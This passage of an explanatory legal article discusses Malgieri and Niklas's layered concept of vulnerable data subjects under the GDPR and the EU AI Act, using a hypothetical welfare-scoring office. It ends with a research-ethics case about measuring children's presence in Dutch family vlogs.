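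Malgieri and Niklas would like controllers to do more than survey vulnerable people. They cite Latifa Jackson and colleagues, who propose that vulnerable groups help design and analyse big-data research, and the Design Justice project, which examines how a design distributes power, risks and benefits. The GDPR allows controllers to work this way but does not require it.

### Stopping the processing

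Malgieri and Niklas argue that if no safeguard is good enough, the controller should not start the processing, or should stop it, because Article 5 requires processing to be fair and lawful. They agree with the legal scholar Julia Powles that people should ask whether to use a harmful system at all before they try to remove its biases. On this argument, the welfare office should give up the scoring if its model keeps flagging people with irregular incomes and the law forbids paying them during checks.

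If the office believes that it can proceed but cannot reduce a high risk by reasonable means, Article 36 requires it to consult the DPA before processing. In WP29's guidelines, examples of remaining risks that are too high include financial jeopardy that a person may be unable to overcome and a leak that threatens someone's life. Ines's possible eviction fits the first example well. The DPA has eight weeks to give written advice and may take six more in complex cases. Article 36(5) also allows national law to require the DPA's authorisation for processing in the public interest, including for social protection. Authorisation would suit this case better than consultation, but Malgieri and Niklas do not discuss it.

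The ordinary procedure depends on the controller's own judgement, so an office that overlooks Ines's layer of vulnerability will conclude that the risk is low and consult nobody. The DPA can still act on a complaint or its own investigation, and Article 58(2)(f) lets it limit or ban the processing. Malgieri and Niklas think the DPA could use this power where nothing can rebalance a particular form of vulnerability.

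Data protection authorities do use the power in this way. In February 2023 the Italian authority ordered the chatbot service Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. But its legal objections concerned transparency and the lack of a valid basis for processing children's data, so it treated the risk to fragile adults as a reason for concern, not as a separate breach.

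### Complaints and access to redress

The GDPR tells DPAs to pay specific attention to children when they raise public awareness. Malgieri and Niklas ask, but don't answer, whether vulnerability should also guide how DPAs handle complaints, carry out inspections and impose fines. They are firmer about redress. Drawing on work by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, they point out that people in vulnerable groups often lack money, legal knowledge and the confidence to use their rights. DPAs, and national legal systems more broadly, may therefore have a particular responsibility to help them obtain redress.

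"Vulnerable data subjects" does not specify the steps, although the GDPR offers some. DPAs must make complaints easy to submit and free for the data subject. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, and lets member states allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. The second option matters most for someone like Tomas, who may not know that the office scored him. Organisations can also go to court, as Dutch civil society groups and a trade union federation did in 2020 when they persuaded the District Court of The Hague to rule against the law behind SyRI, a system that flagged people at higher risk of welfare fraud. The court relied on the right to private life and found the system too opaque to check.

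### The 2023 book and its reviewers

Malgieri developed the scheme fully in *Vulnerability and Data Protection Law* (Oxford University Press, 2023). The book keeps the two distinctions and Luna's layers, and applies them to the GDPR's principles, rights and duties. SCL's *Book Review* (2023) praises its chapter on DPIAs, which uses the structure of an impact assessment to analyse the layers.

In the book, Malgieri also tries to define "significant" power imbalance more precisely. According to Faisal (2024) in *Book review*, he looks at whether the processing interferes with fundamental rights and how severe the effects are. Controllers should ask whether they target vulnerable people, how their techniques use knowledge of people's weaknesses, and how much power they have over the data. For the welfare office, these questions help identify the dependence that all applicants share, but they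 are less useful for distinguishing Tomas from Ines. Malgieri also treats children and mentally ill people as vulnerable by default, while employees and patients may count depending on the context, so some labels again serve as presumptions.

Winau (2024), in *Book review*, admires the project but finds no rule for turning layers into a level of risk. The office may list Ines's irregular income and lack of savings, but neither the book nor the 2020 article gives a way to decide whether these make the risk high, or whether paying her during the checks would lower it enough. Faisal makes a similar complaint about the point at which an imbalance becomes intolerable. The GDPR has no formula for other risks either, but Malgieri's scheme is meant to help controllers decide who needs more protection, and two careful offices could apply it to Ines and reach opposite results.

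Winau also asks who would receive the safeguards. The book argues that controllers should analyse situations and structures, not particular people, so they would not have to investigate everyone's weaknesses. The office need not test Tomas's reading. It only has to expect that some applicants read poorly. Winau accepts this as plainly right, and it avoids creating new records of applicants' literacy or mental health. But if the office does not know who is vulnerable, must it give the safeguards even to people who do not need them? And what should it do when different layers call for different measures?

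The example suggests that whether the office needs to know who is vulnerable depends on the safeguard. It can write plainly to all applicants and keep paying them during checks. It can offer an interpreter to anyone who asks, without recording why. A short letter that suits Tomas would leave out details that Ines needs, but a second page could supply them. Audits are harder, because to find out whether the model treats poor readers worse, the office has to know who some of them are, perhaps through a voluntary study. The reply meets the objection about profiling but leaves controllers to solve the practical problem case by case.

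The book discusses other limits too. A controller may not realise that it is dealing with vulnerable people, and focusing too much on individuals can hide the structural causes of vulnerability. Ines, for example, would be in less danger if her work were steadier or the benefit rules less strict.

Scott Skinner-Thompson, an American law professor, reviewed the book very favourably in Jotwell (2025). He sees the DPIA as an especially promising place to apply the idea, and credits Malgieri with recognising that his own reading is "aggressive (albeit textually strong)". Jotwell publishes reviews of work its reviewers like, so that description is more informative than the praise. The GDPR's text allows the reading, but DPAs and courts would have to adopt it.

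### Amendments since 2025

Malgieri also recommended that lawmakers define vulnerability in general terms and that regulators keep guidelines on its sources and remedies up to date. Winau would have liked him to propose a definition. The Commission did not include a definition in the Digital Omnibus, its November 2025 proposal to change the GDPR and other digital laws.

The rules on DPIAs may be the most important part of the package for vulnerable people. Each country's DPA currently lists the processing that requires a DPIA. Under the proposal, the EDPB would instead prepare a single EU-wide list, along with a list of processing that needs no DPIA (Taylor Wessing, 2025). It would also draft a common template and method. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, support this part of the proposal, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.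 A template could require every controller to consider layers of vulnerability. A list is less suited to this because it names types of processing in advance, so it cannot reflect individual circumstances such as Ines's savings.

Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists changes the proposal would also make to transparency, access to data and automated decisions. One would let controllers refuse an access request, or charge for it, if they can show that the person is abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. That could hurt a benefit claimant who requests her file to contest a refusal. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, but the Commission's draft would still require them to weigh those interests against those of the people whose data they use, and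 it still specifically mentions children.

None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they want to keep the current definition of personal data. Negotiations cannot begin until Parliament has its own position. In early December, Parliament's talks were on hold because its largest group was split, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a report by Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation that favours simpler rules.

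Two other measures are indirectly relevant to these duties. In November 2025 the EU adopted a regulation on common procedures for cross-border complaints, which will apply from 2027, so it would not help Tomas or Ines against their local office. Parliament voted on a separate package for smaller firms in late November 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026). The Commission's original proposal would exempt organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of their processing unless it is likely to create a high risk. The vulnerability of a small firm's customers could then help determine whether it has to keep records.

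## Use of the ideas in later work on AI

If the welfare office's scoring model counts as AI, the office also has to follow the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The Act mentions vulnerability far more often than the GDPR does. In *The Many Meanings of Vulnerability in the AI Act*, Galli and Novelli (2024) count 19 mentions, seven of them in binding provisions, but find no definition.

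Some of these provisions resemble the 2020 scheme, but that does not show that lawmakers drew on it. Malgieri later applied the scheme to the Act. Some other researchers cite the 2020 article, while others write about the same problems without citing it.

### The AI Act compared with the 2020 scheme

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers only systems whose aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It could apply to a lender's system that detects that Ines is waiting for her housing benefit and pressures her into a loan she cannot repay. It would not apply to the office's score, however much the score hurts her, because the score does not work by changing her behaviour.

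The ban takes the particular approach and names three grounds. It also combines the two forms of vulnerability that Malgieri and Niklas separate, since it requires both a distorted decision and a harmful outcome. But the decision need not be about data. For example, Ines could understand exactly how the lender uses her data, agree to it freely, and still take the ruinous loan.

Article 7(2)(h) is closer to the 2020 scheme. It applies when the Commission considers adding a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which have to meet stricter requirements. The Commission must look at the extent of any imbalance of power, or whether the people at risk are "in a vulnerable position in relation to the deployer", the organisation that uses the system. The provision lists status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, and age after the words "in particular", which also leave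 room for vulnerable adults in recital 75 of the GDPR.

Under Article 7, vulnerability comes in degrees and depends on a relationship, much as it does for Malgieri and Niklas. But the article gives Ines no claim against the welfare office, because it only guides the Commission in revising the list of high-risk uses. Galli and Novelli suggest that courts could also use it to interpret the uses already listed.

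Both provisions have earlier parallels. WP29 had linked vulnerability to power imbalance by 2014, and Galli and Novelli point out that Article 5(1)(b) is close in wording to the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Lawmakers could have written both provisions without reading the 2020 article. Only a drafting document could show that they drew on it, and Malgieri does not claim any influence in his commentary on the Act.

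Scholars in Brussels announced a conference panel in LSTS's *CPDP2022 opening event vulnerable individuals in the age of AI regulation*, reacting to a text the Commission had already written. They found the draft ban "very limited" but the wording of Article 7 "very meaningful".

### Malgieri's reading of the Act

Malgieri set out his reading in 2024 in "Human vulnerability in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act", an essay on Oxford University Press's blog. He considers Article 7 the Act's fullest account of vulnerability because it treats vulnerability as a position people can be in rather than a label for them. He also notes that the preamble connects vulnerability with dependence. Recital 58 does so for people who apply for or receive essential public benefits, a group that would include both Tomas and Ines, and recital 60 does so for people whose cases migration authorities decide.

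Malgieri finds Article 5(1)(b) too narrow because he thinks it leaves out employees, gamblers, people with an addiction (for instance to social media), patients without a disability and victims of gender-based violence. The term "disability" does not cover most of them, because recital 29 defines it by reference to a directive that covers long-term impairments. They would need a broad reading of "specific social situation". The recital's only examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities, but Malgieri would include people on lower incomes, migrants, and political, linguistic, racial and sexual minorities.

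Malgieri suggests that the two articles differ because a ban has to be clear and foreseeable, while Article 7 only instructs a regulator. The fines support this explanation. A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and such a fine would be hard to justify if the company could not have predicted which layers of vulnerability a court would find.

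Some article numbers in the essay differ from those in the published Act. Malgieri's "Article 7(h)" and "Article 7(2)(f)" are both Article 7(2)(h), and the provision on codes of conduct, which he cites as Article 90, is Article 95. He also places Article 60 in the context of regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under a regulator's supervision. Article 60 covers real-world tests outside those sandboxes, where it protects people who are vulnerable because of age or disability.

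Malgieri's claim about Article 27 needs a larger correction. The article requires public bodies and some companies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. They must identify the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the risks to them. Malgieri writes that they must analyse and mitigate vulnerabilities in this assessment, but Galli and Novelli report that lawmakers dropped Parliament's proposed wording on vulnerable and marginalised groups. A careful welfare office would notice that some applicants read poorly, but Article 27 does not specifically require it to look for them.

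Galli and Novelli think that guidance from the AI Office, the Commission's body for the Act, could still bring vulnerability back in practice. According to the ADAPT Centre's *ADAPT & Trinity College Dublin Researchers Publish Study on Fundamental Rights* (2025), Marta Lasek-Markey and Linda Hogan have examined these assessments with vulnerability in mind.

Article 9(9) explicitly requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". The supplier of the scoring model would therefore have to consider vulnerable applicants, although the office knows them better.

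Malgieri returned to the Act in *Vulnerability in the EU AI Act* (Rebrean and Malgieri, 2025), written with Maria-Lucia Rebrean, a doctoral researcher at Leiden. They criticise the Act's references to vulnerability as fragmented and ambiguous, and propose a multi-layered interpretation based on vulnerability theory. According to Universiteit Leiden's *eLaw presents two papers on fairness and vulnerability in AI* (2025), this interpretation could guide the Act's bans, its requirements for high-risk systems and its enforcement.

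Article 9(9) leaves the most room for such an interpretation because the words "as appropriate" do not settle which groups matter. Article 5(1)(b) leaves the least because it lists only three grounds, and a theory of layers cannot extend that list. In a second paper at the same conference, on "scalable fairness", Malgieri argues that duties of fairness should grow with the imbalance of power. He keeps the power test from the 2020 article but focuses on the stronger party rather than the weaker one.

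In November 2022, Malgieri also launched VULNERA, an observatory on vulnerable people in data protection, at a conference in Brussels, as Universiteit Leiden (2022) reported. The Brussels Privacy Hub, which he co-directed, leads it with support from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed the launch (Wiewiórowski (2022), in *Brussels Privacy Symposium*). This shows official interest in the topic, but not that regulators adopted the paper's scheme.

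### The Commission's guidelines on the ban

In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on the practices that Article 5 prohibits. They are the most detailed official account of the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines describe vulnerability broadly, as cognitive, emotional, physical or other susceptibility that affects people's decisions or behaviour, but that Article 5(1)(b) covers such susceptibility only if it comes from age, disability or a social or economic situation.

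The guidelines give examples of what the ban covers. One is an AI toy that keeps children playing by encouraging ever riskier challenges. Another is a therapeutic chatbot that influences people with cognitive disabilities to buy expensive medical products. A third, which concerns economic situation, is an algorithm that targets people in low-income postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products. Under the guidelines, some temporary circumstances also count, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but loneliness does not, because anyone may experience it.

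Layers could still matter when a regulator decides whether harm is significant. The guidelines list the vulnerability of the people affected as a factor, along with the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility. Ines might lose her home over a loan that would be a nuisance to someone with savings.

The guidelines also narrow the gap that Malgieri found. The separate ban in Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it protects everyone. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission considers techniques manipulative if they exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situational factors. A betting app that times its offers to a gambler's weakest moments could fall under this ban if the harm is significant.

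The Act gives employees some protection of their own by banning most AI systems that infer emotions at work. Recital 44 cites the imbalance of power as a reason for the ban. Malgieri is right that Article 5(1)(b) does not name these groups, but Article 5 as a whole protects them better than his list suggests.

The word "exploits" is still hard to interpret. Galli and Novelli ask whether a system can exploit a weakness that it has no information about. They compare two cases. In the first, an advertising platform detects a user's money problems and bombards them with offers of expensive loans, which is plainly exploitation. In the second, a health service recommends costly treatments without considering what patients can afford, which may do just as much damage, but as a side effect. Under the guidelines, the ban does not require intent, so the second case is not automatically exempt, but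 it fits more naturally under the provider's duty in Article 9(9).

### Vulnerability in every interaction with AI

Galli and Novelli, researchers at the University of Bologna, think that the Act overlooks the vulnerability that AI itself adds. Tomas and Ines would depend on the welfare office just as much if a clerk assessed every application by hand. Galli and Novelli think that all interaction between people and AI makes people vulnerable, to a degree that depends on how the system is designed and used. They cite Malgieri's 2023 book as an example of a risk-based approach but don't cite the 2020 article, so they offer a rival view rather than a reply to it.

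They draw on research into human-computer interaction and discuss five features of a system: its purpose, the setting in which people use it, its autonomy, how it communicates and how it looks. For example, a therapy program may make its users emotionally dependent and more isolated from other people, and a fluent chatbot can seem to understand and care.

The Act addresses this mainly through Article 50, which requires that people know when they are dealing with AI. Galli and Novelli doubt that this is enough and note that companies may be reluctant to disclose it. In sales research they cite, purchases fell by about 80% when customers learned before the conversation that the seller was a chatbot.

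On this view, as in the 2020 version of the layered theory, everyone is vulnerable to some degree. Here the degree depends on the product, whereas in Luna's examples it depends on people's circumstances. The two ideas are compatible. A widower's loneliness could be a layer, and a companion chatbot built to keep him talking could be the trigger that turns it into harm. Teo (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, human vulnerability and multi-level resilience*, similarly describes AI as worsening existing vulnerabilities and creating new ones.

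Galli and Novelli's legal proposal is weaker than their diagnosis. They want to bring their idea into Article 5(1)(b) through the words "specific social situation". Social psychologists use "social situation" for an encounter with its own goals, rules and roles, and a conversation with a chatbot that acts as an adviser or companion fits that description. But the examples in recital 29 are poverty and membership of a minority, which people bring to the encounter. If every conversation with AI counted, the word "specific" would exclude almost nothing, and there would be little reason to name age and disability. The Commission also excludes loneliness, which counts against this reading. The argument fits better under Article 5(1)(a), which already covers manipulative design whoever the user is.

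Each new meaning also makes the term "vulnerability" harder to apply. A contributor to the law blog Transformative Private Law complains that it has become a "loose umbrella term" for digital risks, one that suggests harm but is little help in interpreting or enforcing the law. The contributor cites the AI Act as an example and repeats other critics' warning that overusing the word can "dilute perceptions of inequality".

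Malgieri and Niklas had already called vagueness one of the concept's main weaknesses. That criticism fits Article 79, which requires regulators to pay particular attention to risks to "vulnerable groups" without specifying which groups these are. It applies less to Article 5(1)(b), which lists three grounds and includes a requirement of significant harm. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* proposes that courts clarify the Act's ambiguities through civil litigation, which would take time and depend on cases reaching court.

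### Counting children in family videos

*From Vulnerable Data Subjects to Vulnerabilizing Data Practices* (Martinez Pandiani, Streefkerk and colleagues, 2026) begins with a real request. A journalist asked Delfina Martinez Pandiani, a researcher in Amsterdam, to analyse a year of videos from a very successful Dutch family channel, which earns money by showing the family's daily life on YouTube. The journalist wanted evidence for stricter rules, and asked how often the children appeared, which emotions they showed, and how many scenes included partial nudity.

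To answer, software would have to find the children's faces, judge their feelings and catalogue scenes in which they are partly undressed. This would create a new, more searchable record of the material that worried the journalist, a problem Martinez Pandiani and colleagues call the protection paradox. Errors could also do harm, since a playful scream might become a lasting record of "high-intensity distress", and a rule based on visible skin might make an ordinary bath look suspicious.

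The technical team went ahead only with a plan to measure the children's presence, and that plan required compromises. Studying one channel would concentrate attention on one family, while studying every Dutch family channel would put many more children under scrutiny. The ethics board encouraged a broader sample, and the team chose four channels. The software would record only whether a child appeared in a frame, not which child, so the team would not create an archive of children's faces. The team planned to run its models on local servers and publish only totals for each channel, without names or screenshots.

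Martinez Pandiani and colleagues conclude that researchers should ask less about who is vulnerable and more about how their own methods make people vulnerable. They name four ways this happens. Researchers can expose people further or profit from their data, for instance through grants and reputation. They can also fix a child in a role such as "the exploited child", or lead families to perform for the software, as when parents coach children to smile. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues turn these points into questions for each stage of a project, and sometimes the right answer is not to do the research.

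The evidence is a reasoned account of one project. The team had paused before running the models, so the paper does not count the children or measure harm from the analysis. It also does not test whether the questions help other researchers make better choices. It does show convincingly that choices that seem technical, such as whether to tell siblings apart, determine how much a child is exposed.

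The title of the paper by Martinez Pandiani and colleagues echoes that of the 2020 article, but the paper cites the article only once in its main text, to support the point that the law distinguishes average users from people who need stronger safeguards. It credits the idea of layers to Luna but describes them as categories such as "especially vulnerable", which are close to the labels she wanted to replace. Its central argument relies much more on the philosopher Judith Butler and on Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's book *Data Feminism*. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues knew the article, but the citation doesn't show that it shaped their argument.

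Luna's theory of layers already addresses part of their criticism. In that theory, a layer comes from a person's situation, and the first duty is not to make it worse. A dataset of sensitive scenes could add a layer to the children's situation, which would count against creating the dataset. Malgieri and Niklas also recognise that research can endanger people and accept that the controller must sometimes not process the data at all. They offer much less help with choices inside a project, such as how many channels to include or how certain a model must be before it reports a child.

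The 2020 article also does not address how looking for layers of vulnerability can itself expose people. In his 2023 book, Malgieri reduces this problem by asking controllers to analyse situations rather than particular people. Such an analysis can establish that children in family videos need care. But to show that one girl appears in far more videos than her brother, the software has to tell their faces apart. By refusing to do that, the team protected both children from a new form of tracking but gave up evidence that might have helped the girl.
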